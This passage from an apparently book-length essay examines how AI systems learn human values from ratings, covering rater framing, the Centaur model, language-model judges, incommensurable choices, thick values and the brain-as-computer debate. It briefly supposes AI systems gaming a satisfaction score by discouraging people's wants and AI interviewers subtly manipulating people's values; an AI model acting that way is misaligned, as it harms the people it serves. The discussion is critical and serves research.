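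In the other, they changed only the question. Some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and a control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" With nine people in each group, the question about outcomes moved answers significantly towards the points formula, but the question about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with unpredictable tunnels, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third formula, but answers shifted significantly towards the regret formula instead.

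There is a decent case for changing how people answer to fit an equation, though it sounds backwards. A developer has to ask raters something, and these results suggest that even small changes of wording can affect the answers, so some influence may be unavoidable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that a perfect description of how people choose might be too complicated for a learner to use. Different questions can also bring out different information worth having. For example, someone who judges outcomes will say that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while someone who judges decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake.

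People already accept this sort of training elsewhere. For example, a nurse who explains that 10 on a pain scale means the worst pain imaginable changes the number a patient gives without changing how much it hurts.

However, the researchers who ran the delivery game had assigned the points themselves, so they knew that they had changed only how people reported their preferences. Nobody can check this when raters judge whether an answer is cruel. If a company trains raters to look only at factual errors, their ratings will agree more closely and fit the formula better, but cruelty will go unreported.

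*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) shows how this can happen on a small scale. In the study, 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry coffee. The robot had to keep the mug upright and near the table, and stay away from a laptop and a person. In some rounds, it named the one aim it was unsure about and asked people to focus on that. Its learning algorithm then treated people as having ignored every other aim, which amounts to setting β to zero for those aims.

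Over ten questions, this helped the learner recover the intended reward more accurately, and people found the questions easier. But one participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named aim over the others, and another preferred to balance the aims themselves. Their concerns were justified. In longer simulations, learning from these focused answers sometimes levelled off or got worse, because people who consider one aim at a time provide no information about how to trade it off against the rest.

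How much this matters depends on why the developer is asking for ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, extension, evidence and authority, and criticises developers for often not stating the reasons for their design choices. If raters are extending the judgment of a company that already knows what it wants, teaching them its standards is ordinary job training. If their ratings are evidence of what people value, the training can contaminate that evidence. If they have the authority to decide how the system should behave, training them to favour certain considerations is rather like telling voters what to care about.

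Choosing a better formula is easier than training raters to fit an existing one. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues moved people to a new game, the regret formula fitted the choices of those without special training better than the points formula fitted the choices of those trained to count points. Teaching raters how to use a scale seems reasonable, but teaching them to leave out certain considerations is much harder to justify, especially when the aim is to learn what they care about.

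### Centaur

Each of these formulas rests on its writer's assumptions about raters. A neural network could instead learn how people choose by training on their choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this on a large scale with a model called Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

Researchers collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote each experiment out as text. They then trained Llama, an existing language model from Meta, to predict the participants' responses. The training added only 0.15% to Llama's parameters and took about five days on one processor.

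Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices it hadn't seen. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These losses correspond to giving people's actual choices probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. The training data included a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and Centaur still predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets instead.

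Its critics mostly accept that it predicts well but deny that it explains anything. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a model of behaviour without cognition. A theory of memory should rule some things out, and no serious one allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that the same method would have learned this pattern just as readily if the data had contained it.

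Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games 64% of the time, but an artificial player's moves only 35%. This shows that the finished model is specifically good at predicting people. It doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' point that training on the artificial player would have produced an equally good model of that player.

Jeffrey Bowers (2025), a psychologist at the University of Bristol, found stranger failures in Centaur. Psychologists test short-term memory by asking people to repeat lists of digits, and most people struggle with more than about seven. Centaur had predicted people's results on this task well, but when Bowers gave it longer lists, it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. It also responded within a millisecond when he asked it to. It had learned what people do in the experiments without learning the limits that make them do it. A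 learner that relied on Centaur could therefore draw wrong conclusions about people in circumstances that no experiment had covered.

Centaur avoids some of the older assumptions. It contains no β, and nobody had to specify a reward function or decide which errors people make. But old assumptions about the mind can persist in its data, because people chose the experiments. Many were slot-machine games and other tasks borrowed from reinforcement learning. Psychologists set the goal in those games, so the choices are good evidence of how people pursue points but weak evidence of what they want outside the laboratory.

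Converting the experiments into text also makes it harder to compare Centaur with people. In one experiment, people had to press a key at one signal and hold back at another, which is hard because the hand is already moving. Centaur read a written description of the task instead. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody had given the written versions to people, so we don't know whether people would behave the same way if they had only the text.

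### Language models as raters

Some developers now use language models instead of human raters, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A language model can compare answers around the clock at little cost, and it can follow a written list of principles. Researchers also use language models as raters. Dandekar and colleagues had GPT-4 score their participants' comments about the car's safety, partly because earlier work had found language models more consistent than people at such tasks.

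In some respects a language model is closer than any person to the rater that RLHF assumes, because it doesn't get tired or bored. But a model that always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may consistently measure the wrong thing. A model's choices can also depend on irrelevant details. Horter and colleagues showed their smaller judge every pair of answers in both orders, because its verdict could change with the answers' position. It also got some kinds of bias backwards, so they used 20 labelled examples of each kind to decide when to reverse its verdicts. They could do this only because they already had correct labels to compare its verdicts with.

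Replacing human raters with a language model also changes how mistakes add up. If a thousand people each misread a few questions in their own way, most of the errors cancel out, but a single model can repeat the same error a thousand times, and its consistent ratings give no reason to look for it.

### Why better prediction is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner can't infer what people want from their choices alone, even if it can predict every choice they would make. A successor to Centaur that predicted people perfectly would have the same limitation. Shah and colleagues met this problem in practice when the learner that best predicted people's moves inferred useless rewards.

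A hypothetical user, Leila, watches short videos until one in the morning and tells her sister at breakfast that she wishes she hadn't. A perfect predictor would forecast both the watching and the regret. One designer thinks Leila's choices at night reveal what she values, and builds an assistant that queues more videos. Another trusts what she says at breakfast, and builds one that locks her phone at eleven. Both designers use the same forecasts, and more accurate forecasts would not settle their disagreement.

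Forecasts are still useful to them. The second designer could predict whether Leila would be glad of the lock after a month, or would resent it and buy another phone. But a forecast can't determine whether her opinion after a month should count for more than her opinion at midnight, so someone has to decide that.

Reward models predict ratings, which can differ from what raters want. If a confident answer gave the wrong drug dose and most raters believed it, a reward model that predicted their ratings perfectly would give it a high score, even though every rater wanted the right dose.

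## What reward functions leave out of human values, 2018 to 2026

A reward model reduces each answer to a single number. Even if those numbers predicted every rating perfectly, they would not show why a rater preferred an answer or whether the choice was hard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe four things that reward functions leave out: concepts such as cruelty, which combine description and judgment; values that people cannot rank against each other; the reasons people use to construct a preference when they have to choose; and goals that extend over time.

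Some of these losses are worse than others. A single score cannot represent a person's inability to rank two options. A reward function can represent a promise if the designer anticipates it. It can also give a cruel remark the right score, but that score does not show why the remark is wrong.

### Cruelty, reasons and promises

Philosophers call words like "better" and "preferable" thin because people can use them to judge something without describing it. Courage and cruelty are thick value concepts. Someone who calls a remark cruel condemns it and also says something about what it did to somebody. People learn to use the word by sharing a practice with others who use it.

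The words of a joke don't settle whether it is cruel. A groom may laugh when his best man jokes about his bald head at the wedding, but the same joke from a stranger on a bus might be cruel. A designer could add cruelty to a learner's list of features, but the system would still need a way to estimate how cruel each joke is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make this point about helpfulness. To judge whether an action helped someone, we have to estimate what that person was trying to do and then decide whether the action brought it closer.

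This objection is stronger against short lists of features than against large neural networks, which could learn to score both jokes correctly. But a low score doesn't show whether a joke was cruel or merely dull. If the groom has lost his hair to chemotherapy, the joke about his head may be cruel, while a dull joke about the cake is still just dull. A network might score the jokes correctly in this case too, but nobody could tell from its scores for earlier jokes whether it would.

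Knowing people's reasons also helps predict what they will choose when their options change. Omar and Ruth both turn down a knee operation in June, Omar because he is afraid of the general anaesthetic and Ruth because she wants to dance at her son's wedding in July. A learner that sees only their choices records the same preference for both. If the hospital offers a date in September, Ruth will accept and Omar won't. If it offers a local anaesthetic in June, Omar may accept and Ruth won't. The learner could eventually tell them apart by watching more choices, but asking them why would be much quicker.

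Promises cause a different problem, because a standard reward function scores each moment using only the present situation and action. A father who attends his daughter's school recital gets the same reward whether or not he promised to come, unless the designer includes the promise in the description of the present situation.

Scoring whole histories instead of single moments would let a reward function account for any promise, but it would also let one fit any behavior. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One utility function that fits gives apples a higher value than oranges. Another gives a value of one to that exact sequence of purchases and zero to every other. Both explain the purchases perfectly, but the second doesn't help predict what the person will buy next week.

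### A lawyer or a clarinettist

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the example to explain the small improvement argument.

Suppose Hana faces this choice and judges neither career better. The law firm then offers her another £1,000 a year. She would take the better-paid law job over the original one, but she still doesn't think law is better than music. If the two careers had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. The raise didn't, so they were not equally good. Options are incommensurable, in this sense, when neither is better and they are not equally good.

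No single score can express Hana's judgments. She thinks neither law nor music is the better career, so the two must have equal scores, since unequal scores would rank one above the other. The better-paid law job must score higher than the original law job, and therefore higher than music too. But Hana denies that the better-paid law job is better than music.

Economists usually rule such cases out with an axiom called completeness, under which a person comparing any two options either prefers one or finds them equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Duncan Luce presented a version of the small improvement argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Luce published the choice axiom behind the noisy-rational model a year later, so the assumption that one scale is enough persisted despite a known counterexample.

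### What a Bradley-Terry learner would record

Suppose a learner asks Hana to pick between each pair of jobs 100 times, and she has to pick one. She takes the better-paid law job over the original one 95 times, allowing for a few careless answers. Whenever music is one of the options, she may as well toss a coin. The scores that make her answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry model are about −0.66 for the original law job, 0 for music and 0.66 for the better-paid law job. They predict her answers badly:

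| Choice | How often Hana makes it | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Better-paid law job over original law job | 95% | 79% |
| Better-paid law job over music | 50% | 66% |
| Music over original law job | 50% | 66% |

The learner has put music exactly halfway between the two law jobs. If each extra pound is worth the same to Hana, it has inferred that she values a life in music at £500 a year more than the original law job, a judgment she has never made.

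According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Bradley-Terry scores can match a set of choices exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. Hana's log odds are ln(95/5), or 2.94, for the better-paid law job over the original one, and zero for each of the other two pairs. They add up to 2.94, so no set of scores can match her choices exactly.

When no set of scores fits all of Hana's judgments, the result depends partly on which questions the learner asks, even if her judgments stay the same. If it asks about the two law jobs ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted scores predict that she will choose the better-paid law job over music 78% of the time instead of 66%. If it never asks her to compare the two law jobs, all three jobs get the same score and Hana appears not to care about money.

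Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that people forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to a learner, because they may reverse their choice when asked again. This mistake could harm Hana, because an assistant that is sure it knows what she wants and thinks she chooses badly has less reason to leave the decision to her. Hana doesn't think the careers are equally good, so an "equally good" button wouldn't help. A "can't compare" button would help only if the developer kept those answers, which Christiano and colleagues did not.

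However, Hana's answers alone don't prove that the careers are incommensurable, because Thurstone's full law can fit them with a single scale. Suppose her impression of each job varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. On days when law appeals to her, both law jobs do, so her impressions of them have a correlation of 0.998. If the better-paid law job is just 0.1 higher on the scale, she will prefer it to the other 94% of the time. Her impression of music varies independently, so if music is halfway between the law jobs on the scale, she will prefer the better-paid law job to music only 51% of the time.

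The Bradley-Terry model leaves out this correlation, so part of its failure comes from a simplification Thurstone had already warned about. To find out whether Hana is wavering around a slight preference or has no preference at all, a learner would have to ask her what she thinks of the careers as well as which one she picks.

### Could one career be better after all?

Hana might also be wrong about her own case. Some philosophers think that one career is always better or the two are exactly equal, and we don't know enough to tell which. If they are right, a correct single score exists, and a good assistant would help her find out more about both careers.

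More information would probably not settle every choice. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, he might have been just as unsure, because he would still have had to decide how much each mattered.

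Another objection is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that the argument fails to distinguish options that nobody can compare from options for which "better" has no definite answer. This is a good objection to the philosophical conclusion, but it does little to help a designer who wants a precise score. If there is no definite answer to whether law is better than music for Hana, a learner that records a gap of 0.66 between them is still wrong.

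Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par". One of her arguments compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo using a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. If a small difference in creativity can't make two artists incomparable, he must also be comparable with the sculptor before that, and so on back to Michelangelo. The weak point is the assumption about small differences, which resembles the claim that losing one hair can never make a man bald.

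A learner needs some way to record that a person has considered both options and does not rank them, whichever of these philosophers is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had such gaps in their preferences, so the problem is practical as well as philosophical.

### What 94 alignment papers assume

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined how far researchers rely on preferences. Two annotators read each of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and answered a list of questions about its assumptions.

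The annotators did not always agree, so some of the findings are more reliable than others. The table gives the share of answers that supported each finding and how often the annotators agreed on the corresponding question. The last column, calculated roughly from the other two, gives the smallest possible share of papers for which both annotators gave that answer.

| Finding | Share of answers | Agreement | Both annotators, at least |
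|---|---|---|---|
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 84% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 79% |
| Lets preferences stand for values | 82% | 85.5% | 75% |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 67% |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 52.8% | 42% |

The findings about measurement and preferences are the most reliable, though the annotators agreed often partly because their answers were lopsided. If two people each answered "measurable" 90% of the time at random, they would still agree on 82% of papers. A statistic called kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 for measurability, 0.47 for preferences and only 0.22 for whether a paper defines values. It can understate agreement when answers are lopsided, but the claim that 79% of papers don't define values is still clearly less certain than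 it sounds, because the annotators evidently had different ideas of what counts as a definition.

The finding about thin values looks the weakest, with agreement of about 53% and a kappa of 0.24. Only 3% of the answers were "thick", so at most about 6% of papers could have had an annotator who chose it. Most of the disagreement must therefore have been about whether a paper was thin or unclear. It would be unwise to rely on the 66% figure, but it seems safe to say that very few of these papers describe values in their social setting.

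The choice of papers also affects the results. Smart and colleagues started with four well-known papers about training AI systems on human feedback, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, and drew their sample from papers that cited them, so it was bound to contain many papers about preferences. They acknowledge that the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising for the same reason, since utility maximisation is built into RLHF.

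Their question about measurement also set a high bar, counting values as measurable only if researchers could record them as data with negligible loss of precision. Someone can fit a reward model without believing that values meet this standard. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, teaches the Bradley-Terry model and adds that it "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". It recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complicated process.

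That is a reasonable defence, but how much it excuses depends on the task. One score is probably good enough for choosing between two summaries of a news article, where people will trade a little accuracy for a lot of clarity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks of this kind. The approximation no longer works for a general assistant that advises people on careers and marriages, and the failure would not be visible in the scores.

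### Caring for someone

Care is a useful test of reward functions because it involves wanting things for another person. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, traces how the relationship between people and AI systems changed as the methods did. When a designer writes the reward function, the person is like a manager who sets incentives. With inverse reinforcement learning, the person is more like a teacher with an apprentice, and the machine takes on the person's goal as its own. With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people are like a focus group, and the system produces what they would approve of.

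Inverse reinforcement learning captures part of care. Children as young as 18 months will hand an adult something out of reach, and a robot that infers goals could do the same for someone who has trouble standing up. Incentives capture less of it. The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths once praised his daughter for sweeping up some crumbs, and she tipped them back onto the floor to sweep them up again. Parents use praise and pocket money as tactics, but their care for a child doesn't consist of these.

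Elsie, a hypothetical 84-year-old, takes ten minutes to button her cardigan. A robot sees her struggling, infers that she wants it buttoned and does it for her. The robot is right about her goal but lets her down, because she wanted to do it herself. Christian argues that care should empower people, including by helping them to need less of it. Kindness is a thick concept, and no fixed rule about buttons can replace it. A designer could fix this case by rewarding the robot only when Elsie does up her own buttons, but on a morning when her hands hurt, she may want help and think it unkind of the robot to stand and watch.

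A carer sometimes has to refuse what a person wants, but a learner that takes a compulsive gambler's behaviour at face value will help him gamble. Christian considers several reasons a machine might refuse: that other people's wishes count too, that his future self would be grateful, that some of his goals are higher than others, or that gambling is bad for him whatever he thinks. We could write a reward function for any of these, but they would sometimes require different actions, and the gambler's behaviour doesn't determine which is right. The problem of choosing between them would remain even if reward functions could represent everything that people value.

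Another of Christian's examples poses a harder problem for preference-based methods than the gambler does. In E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, people live in underground rooms where a vast machine meets their needs. Newborns who look likely to grow up strong are killed because, the narrator explains, an athlete would never have been happy there. A system that scored itself on the average satisfaction of the people in its care would score higher after each of these deaths. Christian concludes that care means accepting people as they are. A designer could forbid killing, but the system could still raise its score by discouraging people from wanting anything hard to provide.

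These examples come from fiction and family life, so they can't show how often real systems would fail in these ways. They do suggest that adding features would help Elsie more than it would help the gambler.

### Values with a grammar

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose replacing preferences with what they call thick models of value. They object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice. For example, someone who puts work before friends shows the same preference whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people.

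Critics of reward functions are also dissatisfied with the main alternative, which is to write values down in ordinary language and trust a language model to interpret them. Suppose an AI system is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system might give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three fit the word "helpful", so the system may respond differently each time.

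A thick model restricts what can count as a value without specifying which values people should have. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which determines whether a sentence is well formed but not what it says, and to a type system, which stops a programmer from making errors such as dividing a number by a name. A thick model might require a value to be part of living well and not merely a means to something else, which would exclude getting rich. It might also require a value to come from an actual practice or from facing a moral situation.

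Their most developed example is a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, from earlier work by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It asks them what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, and records this as a value. Some people who began by saying that the Bible forbids abortion ended up with considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted.
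3. People judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser.
4. An algorithm combines these judgments into a graph and identifies the values that people consider wisest for each kind of situation.

If an interview revealed that Hana is drawn to music by the chance to play with other people, an assistant could suggest that she become a lawyer and join an orchestra, an idea it would never have reached from a score for each career.

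Edelman and colleagues also give a good argument that preferences are not neutral. A researcher could ask about infinitely many comparisons and has to choose among them. Finding out whether someone values integrity requires questions about honesty under pressure, and a researcher needs a theory of what integrity is to know to ask them.

Parts of the proposal have been built, and people have taken part in these interviews and produced a graph. But the method doesn't cover how to turn the winning values into an AI system's behaviour. In their own comparison of the approaches, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

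Checking the results is harder than building the graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its outcome were fair, even if their own value didn't win. That is impressive on such a divisive subject, but people can find a process fair even when it has misunderstood them. A better test would have different interviewers, human and AI, talk to the same people to see whether the interviewers found the same values. It would then ask those people months later whether they approved of decisions based on those values.

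The interview is the step that most needs testing. Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations with AI systems, people may simply accept what the system suggests, which makes its suggestions hard to tell from their own views. Their interviewer is also an AI system. When someone who cited the Bible ends up talking about mentors, the interview may have uncovered a deeper value or replaced a firm conviction with a milder one. A devout person could reasonably object that obedience to God was the value, and that the method had filtered it out as ideology. Edelman and colleagues list the closely related problem of telling moral assistance from subtle manipulation among their open questions.

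The comparison with a type system is itself a computational picture, although the values are meant to come from people's practices. The hope is that values can have a structure that a machine can check. A type checker is useful because a programmer can state in advance what counts as an error, and nobody has yet done this for a graph of human wisdom.

### Richer scores

A more modest reply keeps most of the existing mathematics but changes what a learner can represent. For promises, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest reward machines and temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "he will eventually do what he promised". A reward machine is a diagram of stages, such as "promise made" and "promise kept", in which the same action can earn a different reward at each stage. Reward machines come from computer science, and a designer can use one to track a father's promise without assuming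 that his mind contains such a diagram.

For careers, a learner could keep a separate score for each thing Hana cares about. Suppose the original law job gets 60 for pay and 20 for artistic fulfilment, the better-paid one gets 61 and 20, and music gets 30 and 90. The better-paid law job ranks above the original because it scores higher on pay and the same on fulfilment. Both law jobs score higher than music on pay but lower on fulfilment, so the learner can leave those pairs unranked.

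Wang objects that a learner with separate scores leaves too many options unranked. Preventing the Holocaust scores higher than a piece of cake on lives saved but lower on taste, so the learner ranks neither above the other. It can't distinguish an agonizing choice from one that takes no thought. It also can't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones. A shopper who would be equally happy with three apples and four oranges or with one apple and seven oranges looks the same to the learner as someone who can't rank the two.

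Wang explores using an ensemble, or group of models, to deal with this. In a simple version, each model would weigh pay against art differently, within limits that Hana finds reasonable, and the learner would call one option better only if every model ranked it higher. All of them would rank the better-paid law job above the original. Some would rank music above both law jobs, others would rank it below both, and none would rank cake above preventing the Holocaust. The difficulty is that someone has to decide which weights are reasonable.

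*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces scores with predictions of how often people prefer each answer to each alternative. The goal of training is a way of answering that no rival would beat more than half the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this treats alignment as a two-player game. For Hana, it would rule out the original law job, which loses to the better-paid one 95% of the time, and accept either the better-paid job or music. This fits her judgments much better than the Bradley-Terry scores do. However, the system might then choose one of the two for her without any sign that the choice mattered.

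Wang doubts that AI agents could do much more than pick. People can often settle a hard choice by deliberating, forming a preference they didn't have before without learning any new facts. If Hana thinks it over for a month and commits to music, her choice partly creates the preference that a learner later infers from it. The record would look the same if she had preferred music all along or had tossed a coin. For an assistant, this is less of a problem than Wang suggests, because the best response to Hana's choice is usually to recognise that it is hard and leave it to her.

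### Better models of a limited mind

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend resource-rational models, which assume that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. These models treat habits as a way to save the effort of planning, so going to the same café every day may be sensible even for someone who would prefer a different one. A learner using such a model could give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this approach might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it rules out people who always do the opposite of what they want.

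This is literally a computational picture, also called computational rationality. People do have limited time to think, and assuming this yields predictions about when they will take shortcuts. But the assumption mainly improves the planner, and most of these models still describe what people want with a single reward function. Such a model would tend to attribute Hana's indecision to the time and effort that thinking takes, and to predict that she would decide if she had longer. If the careers really are incommensurable, she may not find that one is better even with more time.

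To deal with this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, such as security or beauty. The person then weighs these evaluations against one another, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides what to do. This separates the person's reasons from the decision and allows for hard choices. The model is also a program, made up of procedures that pass their outputs to one another, and the researchers acknowledge that people don't go through all the stages every time. Because the model has more parts than a reward function, it will be even harder to infer what is in each part from choices alone.

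### Values as webs of language

A more speculative reply is that people don't have a reward function for their values, and that most of what we call values consists of concepts learned through language. On this view, as children listen to other people, their brains build something like a map, in which "cruel" is close to "bullying" and far from "kind". Praise and blame then attach good or bad feelings to regions of the map, and people plan by asking what a kind or brave person would do.

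This account explains why people's values conflict, vary between situations and can change after a conversation or a book, which is hard to capture with a single fixed reward function. It also suits thick concepts, because a word gets its place on the map from how people use it. The account is encouraging for AI, since a language model trained on human writing should acquire similar concepts. The remaining difficulty would be getting the model to act on them, because a system can represent cruelty accurately and still act cruelly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more cautious. They agree that language models may have learned roughly what many value words mean, but think that such models would be poor models of people on their own. They suggest building this knowledge into a more structured account of how people decide.

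This replacement borrows more from current machines than the others do. It describes the brain as a predictive network joined to a reinforcement learner, which is close to a description of a language model after RLHF. Given Gigerenzer's heuristic, we would expect researchers who train such systems to find this account plausible, so its popularity with them would be weak evidence for it. It would be better to test its predictions, such as that people come to approve of an idea after repeatedly hearing it alongside things they already like.

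If they do, the map is a problematic guide to what people value, because advertisers and propagandists could put an idea in a favourable place on it by repetition alone. Edelman and colleagues complain that when a society turns against slavery, a preference-based model records only that its preferences have changed and cannot represent the change as progress. A model based on associations would record only that "slavery" had moved closer to "evil". It would need something more to distinguish people who had been convinced by an argument from people who had heard a slogan a thousand times.

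## The brain-as-computer dispute and people who see themselves as language models, 2016 to 2026

Describing the brain as a predictive network joined to a reinforcement learner assumes that the brain is some kind of computer, which some psychologists and neuroscientists deny. Even if they are right, an AI system could still learn human values, because a formula can predict people's choices without describing what happens in their heads. But the two sides would build different models of people. Chatbots have also given people a new machine to compare themselves with, and the comparison may change what they say they want.

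### A banknote and a baseball

In 2016 the psychologist Robert Epstein, in *The empty brain*, denied that people store memories, retrieve knowledge or process information. He thinks scientists believe otherwise because of a logical mistake. They saw that computers can behave intelligently and that computers process information, and concluded that anything intelligent must process information. That doesn't follow, just as planes having engines doesn't mean that birds have them. But scientists have had other reasons for the idea. Newell and Simon, for example, compared the steps of their program with what people said while solving the same problems.

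Epstein often asks a student to draw a dollar bill from memory and then to draw it again while looking at one. The drawing from memory is far worse, although the student has seen thousands of dollar bills. Epstein concludes that the brain stores no picture of a bill. In his view, seeing bills has changed the student's brain so that she can partly relive the experience.

The drawings are good evidence that the brain doesn't keep an exact copy, but a computer can store a rough sketch too. Epstein accepts that someone who had never seen a dollar bill would have drawn something quite different. The student's brain must therefore have kept something from the bills she saw, and most people would call that a memory. *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information*, published in Nautilus in July 2016, replied to Epstein that information is hard to define but brains seem to process it, as genomes and immune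 systems do.

Epstein makes a better case with baseball. A fielder who worked like a computer would estimate the force and angle of the hit, predict the ball's path and use the prediction to guide his run. In 1995 Michael McBeath and colleagues proposed a simpler method, in which the fielder keeps moving so that the ball seems to travel in a straight line against the background. This brings him to the right place without his predicting where that is.

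A value learner could easily misread this fielder, because his rule may take him along a curve. If the learner assumes that he has worked out where the ball will land, it must explain the curve as noise or as a preference for one part of the field. A better human model would give him a different planner but the same goal, catching the ball. Epstein calls the fielder's rule completely free of algorithms, which goes too far, since a programmer could write it in a few lines. The example counts only against a program that predicts where the ball will land.

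### Reading values from the brain

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, so a designer might hope to learn it from people's brains instead. Epstein thinks this is hopeless. He argues that the same concert changes two listeners' brains in different ways, and that a snapshot of all 86 billion neurons would mean nothing outside the body they came from.

Matthew Cobb gives more specific reasons for doubt in *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain*. Tiny worms at the same stage of development can respond differently to starvation because their synapses, the junctions between neurons, change in different ways. A human brain has the same physical connections under anaesthetic as when awake, but works very differently. Cobb also cites the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who pointed out in 1974 that a perfect simulation of someone's brain would not explain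 it. A simulation of Nadia, who eats every slice of cake she is offered, would also eat every slice, but its designer would still not know whether she likes cake.

Cobb doesn't want to ban metaphors. He thinks comparing the brain to wiring does no harm as long as people remember that the comparison is inexact, partly because every biologist knows that neurons are not wires. He objects more firmly to the newer comparison with artificial neural networks, saying in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". He would rather develop a theory from circuits small enough to map completely, and expects that applying the theory to people will take centuries. If he is right, researchers will for a long time have to judge models of people by how well they work, because they won't be able to check them against the brain.

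In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette rejects the common idea that neurons send coded messages about the world. Suppose a cell in a cat's brain fires faster the further left a sound comes from. An experimenter who has played sounds from known positions can draw up a table and use it to read the position from the firing rate. The rest of the cat's brain has no such table, and the cell may also fire faster when the sound is louder. And when the cat hears something, it turns its head, which changes the sound that reaches its ears. Brette objects that the coding metaphor treats this circular process as a linear one. In *Neural coding* (2019), a response to his critics, he calls the result a "bureaucratic model of the brain", in which facts about the world arrive as reports.

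The same caution applies to dopamine. An experimenter who knows when the juice is coming can match a monkey's dopamine to errors in its predictions of reward. By Brette's reasoning, this match doesn't show that the monkey's brain uses dopamine as a measure of reward. It would be even riskier for an AI system to treat a person's dopamine as a measure of what they value. His objection has less force against the claim that dopamine causes learning, because researchers have changed what rats learned by stimulating their dopamine cells.

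### What counts as a computer

In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap tried to settle the dispute by pointing out that the two sides mean different things by "computer". Many people mean something like a laptop, which carries out instructions one after another, and the brain is clearly not one of those. Computer scientists use a broader definition, under which a computer is physical machinery that can in theory compute any function that some step-by-step procedure can compute. Richards and Lillicrap concluded that the brain is literally a computer in this sense. They thought both definitions were useful, and asked researchers to say which one they meant.

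Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, replied that the words "can in theory" hide the difficulty. A large enough pile of electronic parts could in theory compute anything if somebody wired it correctly, but that doesn't make it a computer. Brette thinks a computer has to be programmable, meaning that someone can give it instructions that determine what it will do. Nobody programs a brain. Evolution selects random changes without a plan, and learning follows rules of its own, so a cat can't program itself to play chess. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed the brain was literally a computer, but only because he thought a separate mind programmed it.

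This is a good reply to the argument that the brain is a computer because a network of neurons could be rearranged to compute anything, but a poor one to the claim that people can be computers. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can carry out a program by hand, and Simon's wife and children did something similar when they followed Newell's cards. Brette accepted in 2022 that educated people can be computers in this trivial sense. Four years later, in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, he wrote that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer in any literal sense. His earlier position was more sensible. It also left open the interesting question of whether seeing, deciding and moving consist of small steps like those in a calculation.

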